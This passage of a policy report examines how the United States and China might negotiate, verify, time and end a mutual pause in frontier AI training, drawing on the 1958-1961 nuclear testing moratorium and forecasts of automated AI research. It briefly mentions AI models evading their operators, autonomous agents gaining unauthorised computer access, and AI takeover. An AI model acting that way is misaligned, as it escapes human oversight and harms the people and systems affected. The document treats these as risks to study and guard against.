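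The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and to take questions from the Chinese side. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University, who thinks one of the best ways to influence China is to show it honestly what America has observed. A briefing would require little of the United States and could change the beliefs on which the bargain depends.

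There is some evidence that events can change Trump's position. He had long argued that regulation would help China, but he announced the joint guardrails while technology outages were spreading in the United States. The outages were serious enough that he replaced the White House cyber director. The timing does not prove that the outages led him to announce the guardrails.

Fear can also lead a government to race harder. Bessent says that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks, and concludes that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence. An accident at an American laboratory would give Washington a reasonable argument for caution, but an attack from China might persuade it to build more AI, so it could matter a good deal which happens first.

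Another reply to Friedman is that each state can act out of self-interest without trusting the other. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in power and that a rogue AI could threaten its rule. The Party probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control and worries more about an American company releasing a model too soon. If so, Beijing has a strong reason to want America to pause and a weaker one to pause its own training, but it might still accept a mutual pause to get America to agree.

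Friedman starts from the same interest in regime survival but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to an agreement that exposes their research and limits their military. As a partial answer, Brundage and Werner (2025) propose in *America First Meets Safety First* that Washington reassure Beijing that it will not use AI to undermine Party rule. They warn that without this reassurance, China might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan.

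They also thought Trump might be a better partner for China than his rhetoric suggested. He makes deals over shared interests and cares less than his predecessors about a liberal international order, which has long caused friction with Beijing. The summits of 2026 partly support this. Trump has met Xi three times, praised him warmly and agreed to things few expected in early 2025, though none of these agreements has required America to give up any advantage in AI.

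### How far specialists think the two could go

The Center for American Progress made the most ambitious of three recent assessments. In September it did not expect a treaty, but it wanted the two governments to begin discussing openly how to moderate the speed of AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also urged this in an open letter.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) says binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and learns from the other. The two could share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. They would avoid sharing techniques that mostly make models more capable, but if a technique made a model 25 percent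 safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan thinks America should want even its adversaries to use it. Talks also let officials judge how seriously the other side has thought about a risk, which is useful even if they don't believe its promises.

McGuire expects the least, and thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, although further dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Opinion within Carnegie also varies. In another Carnegie commentary, Jeffrey Prescott feared that the summit would be remembered as a fatal blunder because both governments had preferred ceremony to action.

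The November meeting fits McGuire's judgement best, since it produced more promises but no known restraint on training. Sheehan's approach has also held up fairly well, because Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods much like the one Sheehan recommended. There is little sign so far of the talks about pacing that the Center hopes for, unless Trump's guardrails turn out to include them.

Sheehan also says America should refuse a deal if China offers safety work only to loosen export controls, because a half-hearted effort will not solve a hard technical problem. This is convincing for research, where inspectors would have trouble telling whether anyone was trying. It is less convincing for a halt in training, because a state that stops only to get looser controls has still stopped, and inspectors can check that it has.

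### From an incident channel to a pause

An incident channel is much easier to accept than a pause because a government only has to report incidents after they happen. Neither state has to stop training, admit inspectors or give up a lead, and either can stay silent if a report would be too embarrassing. A pause would restrain both states every day, and if one secretly violated it, the other could fall behind.

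Even a channel for reporting AI incidents would take some work to set up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at a consulting firm, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He would include any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have any incident involving nuclear command systems reported quickly to the two leaders.

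These rules would be useful if the countries later agreed to pause. Governments that already required reports from their companies would know more about their laboratories, and officials who had discussed real accidents would have some practice telling an error from an attack. But a channel would not reveal a breakout, since a state secretly training a model would be unlikely to report it.

Several proposals fall between the two.

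| Step | Who has proposed it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Center for American Progress, Friedman | Agreed in September; no public threshold for using it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Sheehan | Bessent expects it |
| Human control of military decisions | Friedman, for nuclear weapons | Bessent reports an unwritten agreement on major operations |
| Shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | CCTV, Center for American Progress | None announced |
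| Regular working group on pacing | Center for American Progress | A dialogue exists, but pacing is not on its announced agenda |
| Open publication of alignment and control research | Center for American Progress | No joint commitment announced |
| Limited access to declared civilian data centres | Friedman | Trump is "not looking to open it up" |
| Conditional relief from export controls | Friedman | America tightened its controls on 16 November |

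The Center argues that alignment research is worth publishing even if China does not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use it to make their own models safer. A shared definition of a security threat would help the two states decide when a pause should begin. Friedman would combine steps like these with concessions that either side could reverse, outside help with disputes and fixed notice periods for leaving. He regards Plan A as a distant possibility at the end of that process.

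Limited access to data centres would be the best preparation for a pause, because both sides could try out inspections before their security depended on them. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests on each other's territory. An AI version could begin with one civilian data centre in each country and no limit on training. Neither government would have to give up any lead it has, but Trump would have to let Chinese inspectors into an American building, the kind of access he ruled out in September.

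## How a pause leads to a further agreement, a restart or a breakdown

A mutual pause can end in a further agreement, in a restart that both governments accept, or in a breakdown, where one government resumes training against the other's wishes. Good news about alignment would give both governments a reason to restart under rules requiring the methods that had worked. If the news were bad, they would have a reason to extend the pause or replace it with a longer treaty.

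Ambiguous evidence would leave the states arguing over who decides. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine tests out of ten on average, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight. Ten passes in a row would be only about three times as likely for the first system as for the second. Such tests expose a terrible system quickly, since one with an 80 percent risk fails four times out of five. They help much less with a system that might be just safe enough. In those cases, much depends on the exit rule, the terms that determine when frontier training may resume.

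### Exit rules and who applies them

If the pause has a fixed end date, training restarts then unless both governments agree to extend it. Nobody has to judge the research, and a state gains little by cheating shortly before the restart. But the restart doesn't depend on what researchers have found. A government that wants to restart only has to refuse an extension, and both governments can spend the pause preparing data centres and staff for the restart.

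The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make the end of a pause depend on safety instead. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving the problems they took on, and experts agreed that the resulting methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop superintelligence. Leaders could add further conditions, such as a remedy for mass unemployment. A pause that ended this way would lead to another agreement rather than a return to competition between companies.

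Scher and colleagues leave the details open and set no numerical threshold for any of these conditions. A government that was content with the freeze could find a few respected scientists who doubted the methods and deny that experts agreed. One that wanted to restart could fund research likely to support restarting. Even if both governments acted in good faith, nobody could show that a method works on superintelligence before superintelligence exists, so any expert consensus would rest on extrapolation. Restarting in small steps, with a halt for testing after each, would reduce the extrapolation, but the two governments would have to agree again at every step.

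Under periodic review, the governments reconsider the pause at set intervals. The MIRI draft has a similar process for its compute limits, in which the treaty's technical body could test models trained within the rules and use the results to judge whether the limits need changing. Kokotajlo expects Plan A to work more continuously. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he compares it to how American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly during the Second World War without trusting each other. That alliance had a common enemy, though, and it didn't last long after Germany's defeat.

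A review also needs a default, for when the two governments disagree.

| Exit rule | If the governments disagree | How a state could exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Training restarts | Refuse any extension and prepare to sprint |
| Safety criteria | The pause continues | Dispute good results, or fund convenient ones |
| Review, and both must agree to renew | Training restarts | Demand concessions for renewing |
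| Review, and both must agree to end the pause | The pause continues | Demand concessions for allowing a restart |

The governments could instead let test results determine the default. They might agree beforehand on a set of tests, and that the pause will continue for another year if existing models fail any of them and end if they pass them all. They would still argue about whether a model had passed, but neither could add new conditions at each meeting. Bostrom concludes that decision-makers who expect new evidence should choose a policy for responding to it rather than a launch date. He also says that testing is worth little unless leaders are willing to act on the results.

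A pause also needs a way to settle disputes about cheating. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser is not satisfied, the executive council can order an inspection, and the accused state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, on what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The parties promise in advance not to treat justified strikes as aggression, but it is hard to imagine two nuclear powers keeping that promise.

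### The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and the Soviet Union's mutual pause in nuclear testing collapsed before they had a treaty. They and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an introduction to declassified American documents. Public fear of fallout grew after a 15-megaton American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958, days after finishing its largest series so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. This put President Eisenhower under pressure to do the same.

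Before Eisenhower agreed to stop nuclear tests, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could check a ban. In less than two months, they concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide that a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries then hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

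The diplomats spent the next three years on the questions that the experts had left open. Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors, while Moscow wanted a veto over visits and mostly Soviet staff at posts on its territory. New American data then made the dispute worse by suggesting, misleadingly, that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also passed on a theory, reported in Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop*, that the expert talks had made Moscow less willing to stop testing by showing Soviet scientists how far behind they were. American officials who briefed China on frontier AI would run a similar risk.

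As the first year ran out, Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months to give the stalled talks more time, Time reported, and neither side resumed testing when the extension expired. By spring 1960 the negotiators had agreed to ban everything except small underground tests, which a further moratorium would cover. The leaders had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium at a summit in Paris. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. That August the Americans were suggesting 20 inspections and Moscow offered three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

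The halt ended during the crisis over West Berlin. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, and the White House replied within about two hours, as the Office of the Historian's *58. Editorial Note* records. President Kennedy took two weeks to resume underground testing and waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The two sides exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as all three powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the pause. Moscow left the Geneva talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings.

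The Cuban Missile Crisis that October made both governments more eager for a deal. They came fairly close on inspections, with Kennedy willing to consider five or six a year and Khrushchev two or three, but they never agreed on a number. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In August 1963 the three powers signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground tests legal. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three signatories, though not by France and China. It also made underground testing routine, so weapons development continued. The National Security Archive (2013) found that some underground tests still released radioactive gas that drifted across borders.

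The negotiators did not finish a treaty during the 34-month moratorium. The treaty came almost two years after the moratorium collapsed, and it banned only the tests that each side could monitor without visiting the other. An equivalent for AI might ban the largest training runs and allow research and smaller runs. Governments would find that easier to accept, but much of the progress might then move into the permitted work, as nuclear weapons development moved to underground tests, which the treaty allowed. The U-2 and Berlin episodes also suggest that a dispute over something else, most obviously Taiwan today, could end a pause that has no agreed inspection system.

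Talks can also begin without a pause. The Soviet Union ended a later moratorium in February 1987 because the United States had kept testing, yet the two countries agreed that September to open full negotiations on nuclear testing, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The nuclear testing moratorium differs from an AI pause in several ways. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground or leaves debris that foreign instruments can detect, whereas a training run produces no such signal. Restarting tests a few months early also could not have decided the contest between two nuclear-armed superpowers, while restarting AI training early might. And nobody expected the moratorium to reveal how dangerous the bomb was. The moratorium is therefore decent evidence of how negotiations stall and how a halt collapses, but almost no evidence of whether research findings could help two governments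 reach agreement.

### The chance of a breakdown, and what would be left

One member of the AI Futures Project estimates a chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. At a constant annual risk, that is 6.7 percent a year, 13 percent over two years and 29 percent over five. The risk probably wouldn't be constant, since an agreement is fragile when it is new and whenever one side thinks it could win. A co-author gives a 20 percent chance of a decisive covert project. He considers breakdown a bigger risk, although he thinks a covert project would lead to a slightly worse outcome.

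A broken pause can leave both states worse off than if they had never stopped. The compute overhang would make the new race faster, and the original leader might have lost its lead. Each government would have new reasons to distrust the other. Supporters of the pause would also have used up their political capital, perhaps shortly before they needed it most.

How much worse would a broken pause have to be for racing from the start to be safer? Let $q$ be the chance of catastrophe in an ordinary race, $p$ the chance after a completed pause, $b$ the chance after a broken one, and $d$ the probability that the pause breaks. The pause lowers the overall risk if

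$$(1-d)\,p + d\,b < q.$$

With the risks from Gan's game, $q = 40$ percent and $p = 10$ percent, and even odds of a breakdown, a pause lowers the overall risk if $b$ is below 70 percent. A broken pause would therefore have to be nearly twice as dangerous as an ordinary race to cancel the benefit. If the chance of breakdown were 13 percent, no value of $b$ would cancel it. The comparison may overstate the benefit of short pauses, since two years of research might not bring the risk down to 10 percent. It also ignores every loss short of catastrophe, but even with these limits, a 50 percent chance of breakdown is a weaker argument against trying a pause than it sounds.

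Plan A tries to keep $b$ low by returning both countries to roughly the hardware they had before the deal. It would put new data centres within the rival's reach and, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, might also give each side kill switches for the other's machines. Both would then rely on the agreed fallback stocks of chips at home. Under Gan's square-root rule, a hundredfold growth in compute would make a resumed race ten times as fast, while fallback stocks of four times the original compute would make it only twice as fast.

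One Plan A co-author suggests that the stocks could also include things both sides would be glad to keep, such as the weights of models built with costly safety methods, and large numbers of chips that have a safe model built into the hardware and can run nothing else. Both economies would keep some of their AI without gaining much ability to train more.

Giving each government a kill switch over its rival's machines would solve one problem with mutual destruction, because no president would have to wreck the machines that support his own economy. But it would also give each government more leverage in ordinary disputes. Dividing the stocks in proportion to each country's compute before the deal is meant to soften a breakdown, but it could give the country that started ahead a reason to cause one. If the United States began with ten times China's compute and China reached parity under the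 deal, an American president could restore the tenfold advantage by letting the deal collapse. An equal division would remove that incentive, but the United States would have to accept it at the outset. Under either division, researchers would keep what they had learned, so a new race would start with better algorithms than the old one even if the hardware were identical.

### How much delay is worth its cost

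Even a pause that works has a price. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. His paper counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance $x$ of killing everyone satisfied

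$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which means any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

A temporary pause raises a different question, which is when to stop waiting. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, $p_0$ the risk of catastrophe today, and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best delay is

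$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right) \text{ years,}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Put another way, people should launch once the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
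|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. In Gan's simulation, a year's pause removes about 89 percent of the later danger. That is close to the bottom row of the table and would justify a pause of less than two years. If safety research were a tenth as productive, it would remove about 20 percent a year, and the best delay with a starting risk of 80 percent would be about nine years. The right length therefore depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

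Bostrom also varies the assumptions. The delay in this basic model is longer if people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with their lives. It is shorter if they expect a much better life after superintelligence, or if priority goes to people who are old, sick or poor.

The assumption of a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5 percent, overstates the harm of waiting. The world's 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8 percent of its population a year. With that lower rate, the threshold in the 10 percent row falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, which means a considerably longer wait. The death rate for people now alive would rise as they aged, so the correction is largest for short pauses.

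The number of deaths during a pause would also depend on what AI was allowed to do in that time. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years and face less risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rates. Plan A would keep expert-level AI working on medicine throughout its final pause, so far fewer people might die during it than during an equally long halt under the MIRI draft.

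His own advice is to move quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers get the real system to study. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent developers from ever having such a system, partly because inspectors would then have to check how each side used its systems as well as whether it was training new ones.

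The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits Bostrom's advice about the years before such a system exists, but it fits Bostrom's formula less well, since under that formula the best wait is more than a decade in some of the worst cases. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to cite it as vague support for acceleration, because the calculation is technically correct even though it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem. One reply was that concern for existing people can be part of a fuller moral view, so its implications are worth working out. Another commenter welcomed the paper for pointing out that a pause could harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress.

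The strongest objection is that extinction would also prevent every future generation. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. He had planned to repeat the new analysis with future generations included, but set that work aside. Counting future people does not make the acceptable risk zero, however, because waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

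Bostrom is wary of an international prohibition because a temporary halt could become permanent, with no country left where development could continue. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. He also worries that a body with full control over timing would keep putting off the launch, especially if its members were neither old nor ill and so had less reason to hurry. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so for now self-interest may discourage them from delaying.

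## Whether there is enough time to arrange and use a pause

Critics who call the timetable for a mutual pause unrealistic may mean that an agreement would come too late, after AI systems had taken over AI research. They may also mean that a pause would be too short for researchers to determine how hard alignment is, or that a pause long enough for this would not hold. Lengthening the pause to meet the second objection strengthens the third, because each extra month of research gives the agreement more time to fail. Whether an agreement would come too late depends on how soon AI will automate AI research and how fast two governments can act.

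### How soon AI might automate AI research

Some prominent forecasts became much shorter in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own capability index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and thought most of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

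Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimates to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Plan A would stop at that level.

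These dates are sensitive to their inputs. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from $U$, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. If $U - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, the milestone arrives after

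$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right) \text{ months,}$$

where $U_0$ is the speedup today and $U^*$ the speedup at the milestone. Kokotajlo's median inputs were $U_0 = 2$, $U^* = 20$ and $d = 5$, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months moves the date to November 2027. Keeping it at five months but starting from a speedup of 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, moves it to spring 2029. METR thought that study's estimates were too low, but nobody has a good measurement of $U_0$.

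The forecasters also change their minds often. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was around 2030 before the METR report and is now 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause.

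In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the target without having a superhuman AI researcher in Lifland's sense.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly give later dates, partly because AGI is a more demanding milestone. In July 2026, the community forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general one, which must also assemble a scale-model car. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answers, assuming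 this happens before 2100, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute surveyed the experts in April and May, months before the METR report.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
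| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |

A government could at least partly believe both the first and last rows. AI research happens on computers and produces results that software can often score, so AI might automate it well before law or management. But superhuman AI researchers would presumably speed up everything else, so a gap of more than 20 years between automating AI research and automating those jobs is hard to explain without a serious obstacle.

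### Reasons to doubt the fast forecasts

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for the acceleration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but progress only doubled, so either those estimates are much too high or coding and analysis are a small part of what limits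 research.

The best-documented dissent is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of about four hours at 80 percent reliability in early 2026. Naam compared such results with records of real work inside AI companies. At the same reliability, AI completed research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons estimated from general capability scores were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

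A gap of that size matters less than it seems if progress is exponential. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real horizons doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the dates in the fast forecasts are wrong by far more than two years. But five months is a short record, and another OpenAI measure suggests faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, though people were still central to the work.

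Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR ruled out only one of these inputs, training compute, as the explanation. If spending is the cause, progress should slow when spending growth does, and the feedback that leads to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would be much weaker.

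None of this rules out 2027, so governments would have to decide on a pause without knowing whether they had one year or more than ten.

### How long arms control has taken

Agreements between hostile governments have taken anything from a few months to several years to go from first talks to entry into force.

| Agreement | First talks | Entry into force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 59 |
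| SALT I, on Soviet and American missiles | November 1969 | October 1972 | 35 |
| New START, on Russian and American warheads | May 2009 | February 2011 | 21 |
| Interim nuclear deal with Iran | October 2013 | January 2014 | 3 |

The agreements that were reached quickly built on earlier inspections or talks. New START replaced a treaty that had just expired, and its negotiators could draw on 15 years of inspections under the old one. In the Iranian case, American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman since March 2013, and international inspectors were already visiting Iran's nuclear sites. The interim deal also did much less than a full treaty. Iran froze the most worrying parts of its programme for six months, in return for limited relief from sanctions, while negotiations continued. The final agreement took effect only in January 2016, 27 months after the Geneva talks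 began in October 2013.

The last round of talks on the nuclear test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced an agreed text in ten days. Over nearly five years of earlier talks, each side had learned which terms the other would refuse.

An AI agreement has some advantages over these. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when few parties take part and they have a lot at stake together, and a pause could begin with two. But the United States and China have no expired treaty to copy and no inspectors in place, and by late November 2026 their talks had produced no known text on training. The Iranian timetable is therefore close to the fastest anyone could reasonably hope for.

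### A calendar for a mutual pause

The calendar below adds up other people's estimates, starting from 1 December 2026. It takes negotiating times from the table above, then allows 18 months to build verification equipment (the middle of the one to two years that Astral Codex Ten gives for Plan A) and 24 months for the pause itself. The fast forecast is a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, 13 months after the start date. The slow one is the Metaculus date of October 2032 for general AI, 70 months after the start date.

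| Route to a pause | Pause begins | Pause ends | Margin, fast forecast | Margin, slow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate for 21 months, then build the equipment | March 2030 | March 2032 | 26 months late | 31 months early |
| Negotiate for 21 months and build the equipment meanwhile | September 2028 | September 2030 | 8 months late | 49 months early |
| Agree on a rough halt in 3 months and build the equipment during it | March 2027 | March 2029 | 10 months early | 67 months early |

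The margins count only the time before the pause begins, not the 24 months it lasts. On the quickest route, frontier training would stop in March 2027 and the pause would end in 2029, long after the date in the fast forecast. That forecast assumes nobody slows down, so the pause would push its date back too. The delay would be somewhat shorter than the pause, because algorithms and chips would keep improving and a covert project might continue.

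The result depends more on the forecast than on the route. Going from the fast forecast to the slow one adds 57 months, while going from the slowest route to the quickest saves 36. Every route works under the slow forecast, and governments have time to negotiate properly. If the fast forecast is right, only the rough halt arrives in time, so the outcome depends on whether two governments would stop before they could fully check on each other. Even the halt could be late, because the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027 when Lifland and colleagues filter their full model to match METR's estimate of AI's current effect. Adding an estimate for May 2026 moves that date later.

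The two forecasts also concern different systems. Companies may automate AI research years before any system meets the Metaculus definition, in which case the slow column overstates the time available.

A pause that began after the first superhuman AI researcher could still be useful, because governments could stop short of superintelligence. But they would have to act within months and control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Plan A's deal comes in 2029, at least a year too late if the November forecast is right.

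### Ways to start sooner

A crisis can shorten negotiations. The test ban took effect less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1991, a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and on 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range ones. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later. Neither side signed a treaty or could inspect the other's withdrawals, and the United States later complained that Russia had not finished its part.

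These precedents give some support to people who expect an AI accident to produce a quick deal. But in 1963 the diplomats already had draft treaties, and in 1991 each government was giving up weapons it no longer much wanted. The United States and China would have neither advantage if an accident led them to seek a deal now. The accident would also have to come early enough. If the first one serious enough to change both governments' minds involves a superhuman AI researcher, the deadline will already have passed.

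A rough halt before full verification is the most useful of the replies, because it is the only one that meets the fast deadline in the calendar. The Iranian deal is a fair precedent for halting first and verifying fully later, though only Iran had to stop anything. Gan's model also supports starting early, since detection can be slowest at the beginning of a pause, before the better equipment is ready. It might therefore be enough at first for inspectors to enter the largest data centres and confirm that training had stopped. They would still need permission to enter, which Trump has so far opposed.

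Domestic limits could start sooner than any international agreement. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and then a deal between governments. If American companies halved their pace from December 2026, a milestone then 13 months away would instead be 26 months away. An agreement that took as long as New START would come five months before the milestone, provided the equipment was ready. In Gan's calibration, the United States would stay ahead of China at half pace.

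The companies could do this without waiting for Congress. OpenAI, for example, halted some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. The Indian Express reports that when Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. In a second essay, described in Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei set out what legislation should contain and the steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. So far the companies have shown less restraint than they have called for. METR, which was inside Anthropic when Amodei published his first appeal, found the company improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to KSL.

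### Whether the pause could be long enough and still hold

In his interview with Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that three months would not be enough. He thinks aligning superintelligence will probably take more than a year and is not sure that even a decade would be enough. If he is right, the 24 months in the calendar are too few to solve the problem. They might still be enough to learn more about how hard it is, which would help the governments decide whether to extend the pause.

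Gan's two papers can be combined to show how the "too short" objection meets the "would not hold" one. At the baseline monitoring cost, a pause holds for 18.9 months. Development afterwards would take about another eight, so researchers would have roughly 27 months in all. The companion paper's risk limit needs at least $17.2/a$ months of research, where $a$ is how productive safety research is compared with the assumed rate. A pause that holds is therefore too short whenever

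$$a < \frac{17.2}{27.2} \approx 0.63.$$

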